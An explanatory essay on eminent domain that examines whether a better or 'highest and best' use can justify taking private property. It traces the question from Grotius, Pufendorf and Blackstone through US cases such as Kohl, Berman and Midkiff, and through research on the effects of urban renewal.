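# Highest and Best Use in Eminent Domain and Takings Law

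## What eminent domain is and how better use can be offered as its justification

Eminent domain is the power of a state to take property without the owner's consent. British lawyers call it compulsory purchase, and lawyers in many other countries call it expropriation. Governments use it mostly for land, to build roads, railways, public buildings and utility lines, though they can also take patents, contract rights and other property that nobody can stand on. The legal procedure for a taking is condemnation, and the body that takes is the condemnor. (A city that condemns a house in this sense need not have found anything wrong with it.)

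A legislature can delegate the power of eminent domain to a private company, such as a railway or a pipeline operator. A government can also take land from one private owner and transfer it to a private developer. The hardest question about eminent domain is whether a government may do this because the new owner will use the property more productively, as proponents of the better-use argument claim.

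In the United States, the main limits on eminent domain come from the Takings Clause, the last twelve words of the Fifth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1791: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The clause requires that a taking be for a public use and that the owner receive just compensation. The Constitution never expressly grants the power that the clause restricts. According to *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Congressional Research Service, 2023), it was not until 1875 that the Supreme Court explicitly recognized a federal power to condemn property. The Court reasoned that a ban on taking property without compensation implies a right to take it with compensation.

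Those conditions at first bound only the federal government, but they now also apply to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. In a footnote to *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court traced that extension to an 1897 railway case. The extension matters because states and cities condemn property more often than federal agencies do.

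### From authorisation to transfer of title

Procedure varies between the states and the federal government, but the order of events is broadly similar. A condemnor first needs a statute that lets it take property for its purpose, and some statutes add conditions. The US Secretary of Transportation, for example, can condemn land for an interstate highway only if the state has requested it, cannot get the land in time itself, and agrees to pay part of the cost. For public buildings and other public uses, the U.S. Code's section on *Acquisition by condemnation* lets an authorised official apply to the Attorney General, who must see that proceedings begin within 30 days. The Justice Department's *Land Acquisition Section* brings the case.

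A condemnor normally has to make the owner an offer before suing. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a federal agency should appraise the land, let the owner accompany the appraiser, and offer at least the appraised market value. It should not speed up or delay the condemnation to pressure the owner into accepting a price. Agencies must follow these policies only "to the greatest extent practicable". The *Landowner's Bill of Rights*, a 2022 state document that every condemnor in Texas must give to the owner, lists firmer deadlines. The final offer must come at least 30 days after the first and must at least match a certified appraisal, and the owner then has at least 14 days to consider it. An owner who accepts agrees to the sale only in a limited sense, because both sides know that the condemnor can sue to take the land if the owner refuses.

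The condemnor then files a lawsuit. In federal court, Rule 71.1 governs the case, and the University of Iowa's *Title IX. Special Proceedings (Rules 71.1-76)* reprints the rule. The complaint names the land as a defendant, along with at least one person who owns an interest in it. It must state the legal authority for the taking, the intended use and the interest that the condemnor wants, which may be full title or only a right to run a cable across a field. The owner has 21 days after receiving notice to object. The rule treats an owner who never answers as consenting to the taking, but that owner can still present evidence of the property's value later.

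In the answer, the owner can also challenge the purpose of the taking by arguing that it serves no public use or that the statute does not cover it. Any objection left out of the answer is lost. In Texas, the owner raises the same challenge through a motion to dismiss. Federal courts have been reluctant to accept such challenges. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 1908 the Supreme Court could recall no case in which it had used the Fourteenth Amendment to strike down a taking that a state court had upheld as a public use.

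The next step is to determine just compensation, usually the property's fair market value, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In federal court, the judge sets the amount unless a party demands a jury, in which case the judge can appoint a three-person commission instead. In Texas, the judge first appoints three local landowners as "special commissioners", who hear evidence and file an award. Either side can object and go to trial. The commissioners cannot consider whether the taking is necessary or serves a public purpose.

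A condemnor can take title or possession before the litigation ends. Under Title 40 of the U.S. Code, a federal agency can file a declaration of taking and deposit its own estimate of the compensation with the court. Title then passes to the government immediately, and an appeal does not delay it. If the court later sets a higher amount, the government owes the difference with interest. If the amount is lower than what the owner has already withdrawn, the owner must repay the excess. In Texas, a condemnor can take possession once it has paid or deposited the commissioners' award, even while the owner contests it. An owner who withdraws the deposit can still contest the amount but not the taking, so someone who needs the money to buy another house may have to give up challenging the taking.

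After a taking, Texas owners may be able to buy the property back at the price they received if the condemnor cancels the project before using the property, makes no actual progress on the project within ten years, or stops needing the property within those ten years.

### Property rules and liability rules

An owner facing condemnation has a good deal of procedure for disputing the price but much less for refusing the sale. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) supplied the standard vocabulary for this situation in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, which separates the question of who holds a legal entitlement from the question of how the law protects it. Under a property rule, nobody can acquire the entitlement unless the holder agrees to sell at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, somebody can take it by paying a price that a state body sets, even if the holder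 would have asked for more. A property rule protects a homeowner against a neighbour who wants the house, but only a liability rule protects the same owner when the government condemns it.

Eminent domain is a liability rule with added requirements. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes the general case, in which anyone who values a thing more than its holder does can compel a transfer and pay damages. A condemnor also needs statutory authority and a public use. How many takings these requirements prevent depends on how courts read "public use", and under a broad enough reading they prevent very few.

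Calabresi and Melamed use an invented tract of land, Guidacres, to explain why a legal system might want such a rule. A thousand people each own one parcel, which they value at $8,000, so the whole tract is worth $8 million to them. The 100,000 residents of a neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total, to have a park there. Transferring the land to the town would therefore create $2 million of value. But the owners can guess that the town would pay more than $8,000 a parcel. If enough of them ask for well over $10,000, the total exceeds $10 million and there is no park, even though a sale could have left every owner better off. The residents can also prevent the sale by understating what the park is worth to them in the hope that others will pay for it. The state can avoid both problems by setting the price of the land and taxing the town to cover it.

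Compulsion might be preferable even where bargaining would work. Calabresi and Melamed suppose that the town could spend $1 million to exclude freeloaders from the park and $500,000 on advertising and cocktail parties to get the owners to name honest prices. The park's benefits would still exceed its total cost of $9.5 million. But if officials could have valued the land and the benefits for less than $1.5 million, the bargaining wasted money.

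The weak point is the state's price, as Calabresi and Melamed concede. An owner who says that a parcel is worth $12,000 to him may be bluffing, or he may love the place, and the fact that his neighbours sold identical parcels for $10,000 does not show which is true. The state pays an "objective" value knowing that it may be too low or too high. A small change to their numbers shows how the state's price can hide a loss. Suppose that 600 of the thousand owners value their parcels at $12,000 and the other 400 at $8,000. The land is then worth $10.4 million to its owners, more than the park's $10 million value, so the park destroys value. If the state pays everyone $8,000, the town's accounts will still show a gain of $2 million. The choice of rule remains in dispute partly for reasons like this, and *Optional Law in Property* reports that several property scholars want property rules to be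 the default in property law.

### Two meanings of "highest and best use"

The phrase "highest and best use" comes from appraisal. ALI CLE's *Highest and Best Use in Land Valuation Cases* quotes a standard textbook definition of it as the reasonably probable use that gives a property its highest value. The use must be lawful, physically possible and financially feasible. In a condemnation, this standard helps determine how much the owner is owed.

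Suppose a farmer grows hay at the edge of a town, on land already zoned for houses. The land might be worth $200,000 as a hay field and $900,000 to a builder. If the town condemns it for a school, the appraiser should start from the $900,000, even if the farmer never meant to build anything. Here, valuing the land at its highest and best use protects the owner, because it stops the town from paying only the hay-field price.

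Highest and best use can also be offered as a reason for taking land. A town might condemn a farmer's field because it would be worth more as housing, then hand it to a builder. The potential for housing that raises the farmer's compensation would then also be the reason for the taking. The valuation standard doesn't support this step, because it determines only how much a condemnor owes once it has the right to take. Texas law forbids takings for economic development, while the US Supreme Court accepted economic development as a public purpose in *Kelo*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent, as reprinted by FindLaw, repeats a Michigan judge's warning that no property would then be safe from private interests ready to "put it to a 'higher' use".

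Compensating owners for their land's highest and best use weakens the argument that a better use justifies taking it. If the law already owes the farmer $900,000, a builder who merely wants to put houses on that field could offer the same amount without condemnation. If the farmer refuses, he is either bargaining for more or values the land above that price, and in the second case the transfer may well destroy value. The better-use argument therefore requires a gain that the market price of a single parcel does not already include. The usual candidate is assembly gain, the extra value that separate parcels acquire when one project joins them, as at Guidacres.

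### The better-use argument in five premises

Greater productivity cannot carry the argument alone. A neighbour who would farm your field better than you do has no right to it, and few people would think otherwise if he left a cheque on the doorstep. Calabresi and Melamed's test of efficiency is also weaker than it may look, since it asks whether those who gain from a change *could* compensate those who lose and still be better off. Whether they do compensate them is a separate matter. A version of the argument that could justify force against an unwilling owner needs at least these five premises:

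1. The new holder would use the property more productively. This fails if the promised project never appears, or if the old use was worth more than anybody counted.
2. The public shares in the gain. This fails if the new holder keeps nearly all of it.
3. Nobody could obtain the owners' consent at reasonable cost. This fails if ordinary bargaining would have secured the land, or other land that would do as well.
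4. Compensation makes the loser whole. This fails if the owner, with the money in hand, is still worse off than before.
5. A body entitled to decide has decided. This fails if the body lacks legal authority, or if it answers to the new holder and not to the public.

American law has a counterpart for most of these premises. The public-use condition corresponds to the public's share in the gain, and authorisation by statute to the right to decide. Just compensation corresponds to making the loser whole. Justia's *Just Compensation* quotes the Supreme Court's description of it as "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken". The duty to negotiate is a looser match for the premise about consent, because a refusal shows only that the owner turned down that offer. No separate step in the procedure tests whether the new use would be more productive. A federal complaint must state the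 use for which the condemnor wants the land, but Rule 71.1 does not require it to show that this use is better than the present one.

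## The sovereign's superior right: Grotius, Pufendorf, Vattel and Blackstone

The European jurists who developed the theory of eminent domain in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries asked why a ruler may take a subject's property and what he owes the owner afterwards. They wrote about rulers who needed land for roads and city walls, or who had to give up a subject's property to make peace with an enemy. They rarely asked whether a new holder would use land better than the old one. Their answers still matter to the better-use argument because the power to take land could reach much further if it comes from owning all the land than if it comes from governing the people who own it.

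### Necessity, utility and the duty to pay

The term "eminent domain" goes back to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who called the power *dominium eminens*, or superior ownership. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he distinguished private rights, which exist for each individual's advantage, from the superior right that a state holds over individuals and their property for the public good. (An older English translation, reprinted by LexBlog (2025), has "eminent and superior" for "superior.") He thought that the sovereign's right to a subject's goods outranked the owner's where the public good was at stake, and that a subject's duty to contribute when the state needed money came before his duty to pay his creditors.

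Grotius required that a taking serve public utility and that the state compensate the owner from common funds if possible. In a later chapter, *On the Public Faith, by Which War is Concluded*, he explained how much the first requirement allows. Private people may sometimes infringe on another's property in extreme necessity, as a traveller might break into a hut to survive a blizzard, but a state may use, destroy or give away a subject's property whenever the public good is concerned. He reasoned that the founders of society intended private interests to give way. Grotius inferred this intention without documenting it, so a reader who doubts that people would agree to so much in advance can reject his conclusion.

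This condition can support the better-use argument. If a larger harvest or more houses count as a public good, Grotius's wording allows a state to take a field to get them. But he also held that taking another person's belongings merely for one's own advantage is against natural law, so a gain to the new holder alone would not justify the taking.

Grotius held that a state too poor to compensate the owner still owes the money, and that the owner's claim is only suspended until the state has the means to pay. His rule on payment was therefore stricter than "if possible" suggests.

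The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf would have allowed fewer takings. In *On the power of sovereign authority over property within the state*, a chapter of his 1673 handbook on the duties of citizens, he wrote that sovereigns could regulate the use of property that citizens fully owned, tax it and, in a national emergency, seize it. Pufendorf treated a seizure as a contribution far above the owner's normal share, and he wanted the treasury or the other citizens to refund as much of the excess as possible. Suppose a town of 100 equally wealthy households seizes one household's barn, worth £1,000, to store grain during a siege. The owner's share of the cost is £10, so the rest of the town owes him £990.

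The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel reasoned similarly in *The Law of Nations* (1758), where he compared the owner to a merchant whose cargo is thrown overboard to save the ship. This reasoning explains why the owner deserves payment even when the taking is right. It also assumes that the expense is common. If the town gives the barn to a neighbour who will only store more of his own grain there, the other households have no reason to pay for it, and the owner has no reason to give it up.

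Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who presided over the Supreme Court of Holland, Zealand and West Friesland, doubted that anybody could separate Pufendorf's necessity from Grotius's utility. "What one calls utility another will call necessity", he wrote in *Quaestionum Juris Publici Libri Duo* (1737). He gave the example of city walls, which a city has to build in peacetime, when they look merely useful, because walls built as the enemy approaches seldom hold. He therefore accepted both grounds, but he insisted that the ruler take no more than the purpose required and pay for it, and he called a ruler who thought otherwise "a bandit rather than a prince".

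Bynkershoek objected to taking property for pleasure or ornament. He approved of the Roman senate for siding with Marcus Licinius Crassus, who refused to let an aqueduct cross his land when it was said to be only for these ends. He disapproved of the 1574 charter for the university at Leiden, which let the city take private houses to adorn the place and give the students somewhere to relax. The charter required payment, so he objected only to the purpose.

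Bynkershoek said less about who should judge the purpose. He left the decision to the ruler and assumed the ruler would have correct principles. A dispute in his own province shows how little this settles. In 1732 the Estates of Zealand, its governing assembly, took over feudal rights that had belonged to William III of Orange, apparently fearing that a later heir would use them against the province's liberties. William's heir refused the price, so the Estates set the money aside for safekeeping and kept the rights. Holland and some other provinces supported Zealand, while others complained of injustice. Bynkershoek thought it prudent not to say who was right.

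### Blackstone's road

The English jurist William Blackstone published the first volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in 1765, and American lawyers relied on it heavily. A chapter that the Liberty Fund reprints as *Blackstone on the Absolute Rights of Individuals* ranks property as the third absolute right of every Englishman, after personal security and personal liberty. Blackstone wrote that the law's regard for property is so great that it will not authorise the least violation of it, "not even for the general good of the whole community".

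Blackstone then imagined a new road through somebody's grounds. The road might benefit the public greatly, but he said that nobody could lawfully build it without the owner's consent. He thought it dangerous to let any private man, "or even any public tribunal", judge what the common good requires. He also argued that nothing was more important to the public good than protecting private rights, so it was a mistake to set one against the other.

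A few lines later, Blackstone allowed the road. Parliament can make the owner acquiesce, and frequently does, as long as it gives him "a full indemnification and equivalent" for his injury. The public then acts as an individual "treating with an individual for an exchange", and Parliament only obliges the owner to sell at a reasonable price. Blackstone added that Parliament uses this power with caution and that no other body has it.

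Opponents of broad takings tend to quote the start of the passage, as Justice Clarence Thomas did in his *Kelo* dissent. They can also use Blackstone's distrust of tribunals against a redevelopment agency that decides for itself what a city needs. Defenders of broad takings can point out that Blackstone gave no list of permitted purposes. In his account, an owner facing an Act of Parliament has a right to full payment but no veto. They can also reply that a legislature authorised the agency. Blackstone's example doesn't settle the dispute, because it involves a public road, and he did not discuss a forced sale to a private buyer with more profitable plans.

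Blackstone's comparison with a bargain also overstates the owner's protection, because the owner cannot refuse to sell. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, he described a liability rule in the language of a property rule. He also used "full equivalent" and "reasonable price" as if they were the same amount, though they may differ for an owner who wanted to stay.

### Reserved title or a power of government

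These writers could base the power to take property on either of two theories. Under the theory of reserved title, the state originally held all the land and granted it to private owners subject to a right to take it back. Feudal law gave this theory some support, since every landholder in England in theory held land from the Crown. Under the theory of governmental power, the land belongs to its owner, but the state can take it as an exercise of government, just as it can levy taxes or declare war.

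Grotius named the power after ownership but treated it as a power of government. He wrote that sovereigns can dispose of their subjects' property only as sovereigns. Pharaoh had a further right because he had bought all the land in Egypt, and sovereignty alone could not have given him that right. Grotius also described a kingdom as a trust that the ruler holds for the people, and he held that a ruler could not cede part of it without that part's consent. Bynkershoek wanted to rename the power *imperium eminens*, or superior authority, and quoted the Roman philosopher Seneca's statement that kings have power over all things while ownership belongs to individuals. Pufendorf's chapter leaves some room for reserved title. He thought that citizens' right to property they had received from the sovereign depended on the sovereign's discretion, and he applied his three limited rights only to other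 property.

The theory that eminent domain is a governmental power explains more of the law than the theory that the state reserved a title to the soil, because such a title cannot explain how a state takes a debt or a patent. Bynkershoek's version of the power covers movable goods and legal claims as well as land, and Grotius's covers rights under a contract.

The two foundations have different consequences for compensation. If the state reserved a right to run roads across the land it granted, an owner who loses a strip to a road loses nothing that was ever fully his. The state might pay him out of kindness, or because the grant promised payment, but the taking itself creates no debt. If the land was simply his, the state has caused him a loss and has to justify making him bear it. Even then, the state doesn't automatically owe him payment, since taxation is also a power of government and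 no one expects compensation for a tax. A taking differs from a tax because, as Pufendorf argued, it puts on one person a burden that everyone should share.

The difference is larger for land that somebody wants to take only because the owner underuses it. A landlord may care how well a tenant farms, and may replace a poor tenant with a better one if the lease allows it. A state with reserved title could claim the same interest, but only if the original grants were conditional on good use or let the state remove the holders at will. A state that merely governs has no landlord's interest in the yield. It needs a public purpose, and the fact that a field could produce more is not in itself a public purpose.

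A government can usually supply the missing purpose, however, by saying that the town needs houses on the same field. That may well be enough under Grotius's test of public utility. Under Pufendorf's test of emergency, a poor hay crop would not justify a taking, though a famine might. Underuse alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to exercise the sovereign's superior right, but how much this protects the owner depends on how broadly the public good is defined.

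### American practice before 1876

In colonial and revolutionary America, governments often took land without paying for it, especially unimproved land for roads. Land was so abundant that an owner could replace a strip of forest cheaply. Defenders of the practice initially invoked the Crown and later republicanism, which put the common good first. Most Americans did not yet accept that a state must always pay for what it takes.

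The Heritage Foundation notes, however, that the colonial charters of Massachusetts and the Carolinas provided for some compensation. Vermont's 1777 constitution stated that an owner whose property was taken for public use "ought to receive an equivalent in money", and Massachusetts adopted a compensation clause in 1780. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which organised the territory north of the Ohio River, also required just compensation.

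The states requested most of the Bill of Rights in some form when they ratified the Constitution, but according to the Heritage Foundation's *Takings Clause*, none of them requested the federal takings clause. James Madison added it without explaining why, and almost no discussion of it survives. His first draft referred to an owner giving up property "where it may be necessary for public use". The final text drops the word "necessary", but too little debate is on record to conclude that Congress had chosen Grotius over Pufendorf. Treanor (1995), in *The Original Understanding of the Takings Clause and the Political Process*, argues that the early takings clauses covered physical seizures but not regulations that lowered a property's value. He attributes this narrow scope to the founding generation's belief that the political process was especially likely to fail people whose physical possession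 of property was at risk.

The Fifth Amendment did not yet bind the states, and South Carolina's judges soon divided over whether a state had to pay at all. In *Lindsay v. Commissioners* (1796), landowners tried to stop a new city street because the statute authorizing it gave them no compensation for their land. Judges Grimke and Bay ruled against them. They held that every community had retained the power to take land for roads when it first formed, and that all private rights were subject to that power. They added that South Carolina's legislature had used this power since civil government began there.

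Judges Burke and Waties agreed that the state could take the land but thought it had to pay. Waties cited Vattel, Bynkershoek and Blackstone for this. The state's side replied that the street would do the owners no injury, so there was nothing to compensate. Waties answered that the legislature could not be the judge of that. He observed that when Parliament authorised a road from Blackfriars Bridge in London, it let a jury value the land, even though the road probably raised the value of some neighbouring property.

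Waties also told a story about an Ottoman sultan who wanted to build a mosque in Constantinople. Every owner on the site sold except one Jewish householder, who refused a very high price. The sultan's mufti, a legal scholar, advised that the sultan could not take the house outright but could compel the man to lease it at full rent for as long as the sultan liked. Waties took this to show that even a despot has to pay. But the householder still lost the use of his home to a project he had refused to join. The judges were evenly divided, so the landowners' motion failed.

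The federal government at first depended on the states to condemn land for it. In *Orr v. Quimby* (1874), a New Hampshire court found only four reported cases on whether a state could do this. Courts had upheld such laws in Maryland, California and Massachusetts, but not in Michigan. If neither a state nor the federal government could condemn land for a federal building, one unwilling owner could block its construction.

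The Supreme Court removed this difficulty in *Kohl v. United States* (decided in March 1876, though often dated 1875). The federal government wanted land in Cincinnati for a post office, a customs office and other public buildings. Justice William Strong, writing for the majority, called the power of eminent domain essential to the government's "independent existence and perpetuity". He reasoned that neither an obstinate owner nor any other authority could be allowed to keep the government from doing its work. Justice Stephen Field dissented because he could find no statute that let the federal courts hear such a case. Seven years later, in *United States v. Jones*, Field wrote for a unanimous Court that eminent domain belongs to every independent government and needs no constitutional recognition.

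*Kohl* therefore rests on governmental power and needs no theory of reserved title. Strong's argument works well for a post office, because a government cannot deliver the mail if it cannot get a site for one. The argument is much weaker for a city that wants to replace a shopkeeper with a more profitable one. The city would first have to show that raising local incomes or tax revenue is also part of a government's job, and that it cannot do this without the shopkeeper's land.

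## Public use before Kelo: mill dams, mines, slum clearance and land reform

American courts have read "public use" in the Fifth Amendment in two ways. Under the narrow test, the public must own the property afterwards or have a right to use it. A road passes this test, and so does a private railway that has to carry anyone who pays the fare. Under the broad test, the taking only has to serve a public purpose, so the new owner can keep the public out as long as the public benefits in some other way. Whether the government can take a shopkeeper's land to help a city's economy, without giving the public a right to enter it, depends on how courts read the term.

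### The two tests and the rule against taking from A to give to B

In *Kelo*, the Supreme Court wrote that many state courts endorsed the narrow test in the mid-nineteenth century and then gradually moved away from it. The test was hard to apply, partly because courts had to decide how much of the public needed access, and at what price. A golf club that admits anyone who pays $5,000 a year, for example, is in a sense open to the public. The test can also allow too much. Nevada's supreme court observed in 1876 that it would let a legislature condemn private land for hotels and theatres, since the public uses both.

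Public access doesn't guarantee a good motive either. In 1924 the city council of Manhattan Beach, California, voted to condemn a seaside resort that Willa and Charles Bruce ran for Black visitors, saying it wanted the land for a park. A park easily satisfies the narrow test. But Saxer (2025) recounts in *The Truth About Midkiff Justifies Kelo's Reversal* that the real motive was white residents' racial hostility, and that the city built no park until 1956. Los Angeles County returned the land to the Bruces' heirs in 2022.

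The problem with the broad test is that almost any taking passes it. Almost any transfer to a richer user brings in some extra tax revenue, and a court that accepts every such benefit has no grounds for rejecting a taking. Weighing the benefits instead would require the court to second-guess an elected legislature about dams and housing, and American courts have mostly preferred to defer.

Whichever test they use, courts also recognise a rule against taking property from one private person simply to give it to another. Its best-known statement comes from Justice Samuel Chase in *Calder v. Bull* (1798). Chase wrote that no legislature could rightfully enact a law that "takes property from A. and gives it to B", because it would be against all reason for a people to entrust it with such a power. His remark did not decide the case, in which the Court upheld a Connecticut law granting a new hearing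 over a disputed will. In the same case, Justice James Iredell denied that judges could strike down a statute merely because it offended natural justice.

As the Supreme Court stated it in *Kelo*, the modern rule forbids a state to take A's property for the "sole purpose" of transferring it to B, even if the state pays A. The word "sole" makes the rule much weaker, because under the broad test a believable public benefit is enough to show that B's gain was not the only purpose, even though B will nearly always gain from the transfer.

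### Mill dams, ditches and ore buckets

Legislatures made owners give way to more productive neighbours long before anyone spoke of economic development. Several American colonies passed Mill Acts, and many states later did the same. A water mill needs a drop in the river, and a dam that creates one can also flood meadows upstream. Without a statute, the owner of a flooded meadow could sue and might get the dam removed. A Mill Act let the mill owner keep the dam and pay damages instead. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, it replaced a property rule with a liability rule. The farmer usually kept title to the meadow, though he may have lost the use of it.

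The early gristmills fit the narrow test fairly well, because the law often required them to grind anyone's grain for a fixed toll. Justice Thomas relied on this in his *Kelo* dissent. But legislatures later extended the Acts to textile mills and other factories, which had no duty to serve the public.

The Supreme Court considered one of these later Acts in *Head v. Amoskeag Manufacturing Co.* (1885). A New Hampshire textile company had built a dam that flooded Head's land, and the state's Mill Act allowed this if the company paid the assessed damages plus 50%. Justice Horace Gray upheld the Act but declined to decide whether powering a private factory was a public use. He treated the Act as regulating the competing rights of owners along the same river, since one owner often cannot use the current fully without affecting the others.

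In the same month, Gray wrote the Court's opinion in *Cole v. City of La Grange*, which held that Missouri could not authorise a city to issue bonds to help a private iron and steel company. The shared river in *Head* explains the difference between the two cases better than the value of manufacturing does, because a steelworks might have done as much for a town as a cotton mill. Most land that a developer wants is not part of a common resource like the river, so *Head* is weaker support for the better-use argument than it first appears.

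The western cases come closer to that argument. In *Fallbrook Irrigation District v. Bradley* (1896), the Court upheld a California system that taxed landowners to irrigate a district, even though the water would go to them and not to the public at large. In *Clark v. Nash* (1905), it let a single Utah farmer widen a ditch across his neighbour's land to water his own. A year later, in *Strickley v. Highland Boy Gold Mining Co.*, it let a mining company run an aerial bucket line over another's mining claim to carry ore to the railway. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that these cases showed "the inadequacy of use by the general public as a universal test".

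The law allowed the taking in *Clark*, though the neighbour had not misused his land, because irrigation would make another man's farm productive and Utah's economy depended on irrigated farms. But the Court stressed Utah's dry climate and said it was not approving every taking that might develop a state's natural resources.

The facts of *Clark* and *Strickley* also made the takings easier to defend. The ditch and the bucket line each crossed a strip of land, and the owner kept the rest. The farmer couldn't move the creek and the mining company couldn't move the ore, so they had few alternative routes. One neighbour's refusal could leave a field dry or a mine idle. These are good reasons to make an owner accept a ditch, but much weaker reasons to force him out of his house for offices that could be built elsewhere.

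### The department store in Southwest Washington

The broad test took its modern form in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berman v. Parker* (1954). Congress had passed a redevelopment act for the District of Columbia in 1945, after finding that substandard housing and blighted areas there harmed public health, safety and morals. Under the act, a planning commission drew up a plan for an area, and the District's commissioners approved it after a hearing. A land agency could then buy or condemn everything in the area. Land for streets and schools stayed public, and the agency could sell or lease the rest to private developers, who had to follow the plan. The agency was to prefer private developers to public agencies.

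The first project was Area B, in Southwest Washington. Surveys found that 64.3% of the dwellings there were beyond repair and only 17.3% were satisfactory. Nearly 58% had outside toilets, 60% had no bath and 29% had no electricity.

Area B also contained a department store at 712 Fourth Street. It had belonged to Max Morris, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, and his executors sued to keep it. The store was not a dwelling, and the University of Maryland School of Law's *Judge Simon E. Sobeloff, 1894-1973* describes it as well maintained. The executors accepted that the government might take property to eliminate slums, but they objected to its taking a sound store to create a "better balanced, more attractive community", especially when another private business might get the site. The trial court broadly agreed with this distinction and upheld the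 act only by reading it to allow condemnations reasonably necessary to clear or prevent slums.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that limit. Justice William Douglas wrote that once a legislature has spoken, "the public interest has been declared in terms well-nigh conclusive", and that courts have an extremely narrow role in reviewing that judgment. If Congress wanted the capital to be beautiful as well as sanitary, the Fifth Amendment did not prevent it. Eminent domain was merely a means to that end, and Congress could use private developers.

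Douglas answered the point about the store by treating the area as a single unit. The planners believed that tearing down only the bad buildings would let the slum return, because its causes included overcrowding, poor street layouts and a lack of parks. The whole area therefore needed a new design, and the agency could take property for it even if that property was "innocuous and unoffending" by itself. Douglas added that integrated plans would suffer greatly if "owner after owner" could resist by arguing that his own building did no harm.

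That is a reasonable argument for letting planners take some sound buildings, but it does not show that this plan required taking this store. A new street might have had to run through the site, or the planners might have found it tidier to clear everything. The executors could not make the government prove which was true, because Douglas also held that courts should not review the boundary of a project or the need for a particular parcel. The act did not define "slum" or "blighted area", so the officials who drew the boundary had a great deal of freedom.

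Area B had 5,012 residents, 97.5% of whom were Black. The opinion reports this figure without discussing it. The plan required at least a third of the new homes to be low-rent, at no more than $17 a month per room, but it did not guarantee that former residents could return. Just compensation also did little for tenants, because it goes to those with a legal interest in the building, and a family renting by the month has very little. Saxer quotes the historian Richard Rothstein, who observed that "slums" and "blight" were widely understood at the time as euphemisms for African American neighbourhoods. The plumbing in Area B was terrible, but this does not settle whether the residents were better off after the city demolished their homes.

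### What urban renewal did to cities

Area B was an early example of a much larger effort. The Housing Act of 1949 offered federal money to cities that cleared and redeveloped blighted areas, and by 1974 the federal government had supported more than 2,100 projects with grants worth about $53 billion in 2009 dollars. By mid-1966, approved projects had cleared or were due to clear over 400,000 homes, which meant moving more than 300,000 families, just over half of them nonwhite. Collins and Shester (2011) report these figures in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*, where they also tried to measure whether the programme made cities richer.

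Declining cities may have applied for more grant money, which would make a simple comparison of cities by grant size misleading. Collins and Shester instead used the timing of state laws, which cities had less control over. A city could not take part until its state passed a law letting a local agency condemn land for private redevelopment, and some states did so much later than others. Because the programme closed to new funding in 1974, cities in those states had less time to apply. Each additional year of eligibility was associated with about $10 more in grants per resident.

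Using this variation across 458 cities, Collins and Shester estimated that an extra $100 in grants per resident raised a city's median family income in 1980 by 2.4% and its median property value by 6.9%. The median city received $122, which implies gains of roughly 3% and 8%. The estimated effects on employment and poverty were favourable but too imprecise to be conclusive. Among about 1,500 rural counties, they found no sign that those in states that acted early had done better, which suggests that the cities' gains did not simply reflect better general conditions in those states.

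Courts in Georgia, South Carolina and Florida delayed urban renewal because they read "public use" too narrowly to allow it. As a check, Collins and Shester used these rulings in place of the dates of the state laws and got generally similar results. The narrower of the two tests of public use therefore seems to have slowed growth somewhat in those states' cities, though three neighbouring states are a small basis for that conclusion.

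The results support the premise that new users can make land more productive, but they show less about who gained. The effects were weak for whole counties, so city centres may have attracted business that would otherwise have gone to their suburbs. The dates of the state laws varied little in the Northeast and Midwest, so the estimates are less certain for the old industrial cities. Collins and Shester also did not compare the gains with the total cost, which included a large but unknown amount of private investment as well as the losses of people who had to move.

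A city's median income can rise because its residents earn more or because richer people replace them. Collins and Shester found no sign that renewal pushed Black or less educated residents out of the city. But What Works Growth's *How to evaluate estate renewal* points out that city-wide figures can miss harmful displacement between neighbourhoods. Such figures also cannot rule out that richer households of similar education and ethnicity replaced those who left.

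### Land reform in Hawaii

In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), thirty years after *Berman*, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could take land from its owners and sell it to their tenants. In the mid-1960s, Hawaii's legislature had found that the state and federal governments owned almost 49% of the state's land and that 72 private landowners held another 47%. On Oahu, the most urbanised island, 22 landowners held 72.5% of the fee simple (full ownership) titles. Many families owned a house but leased the ground under it. The legislature concluded that this concentration of ownership inflated land prices and harmed the public welfare.

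Hawaii's legislature first considered ordering the large owners to sell to their tenants. The owners objected that they would owe heavy federal taxes on the sales, and said these taxes were the main reason they leased the land instead of selling it. The Land Reform Act of 1967 therefore used condemnation, partly because federal law taxed an involuntary sale less severely.

Tenants living on single-family lots in a tract of at least five acres could ask the Hawaii Housing Authority to condemn the land. If 25 eligible tenants applied, or tenants on half the lots if that was fewer, the authority could hold a hearing on whether the purchase would serve the act's purposes. It then acquired the owner's title at a price set by negotiation or a condemnation trial, and could sell each tenant the lot under his house. No buyer could have more than one lot. The authority could lend a tenant up to 90%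 of the price, but in practice the tenants supplied all the money for the condemnation awards.

A federal appeals court called this a "naked attempt" to take A's property for B's private use. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent, though Justice Thurgood Marshall took no part. Justice O'Connor wrote that a compensated taking satisfies the public-use requirement if it is "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose". Breaking up an oligopoly was such a purpose, and it did not matter that the state never used the land. She accepted the legislature's reasoning that the market was malfunctioning if many tenants were willing but unable to buy their lots at fair prices. She added that the act might fail to fix this, but the legislature needed only a rational belief that it would work. A taking solely to benefit a particular private party would still be void.

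"Oligopoly" was an incomplete description of the owners. The largest private landowner on Oahu was the Bishop Estate, a trust that the Hawaiian princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop had created to educate Native Hawaiian children. Saxer, responding to research by Ezra Rosser, notes that the princess left instructions not to sell the land unless necessary. In a brief to the Court, the Office of Hawaiian Affairs said that many of the tenants were affluent people in Honolulu's best neighbourhoods, and objected that the act did nothing to create new homes. The federal and state governments together held more than half of Oahu, over three times the Bishop Estate's share, but the act did not apply to their land.

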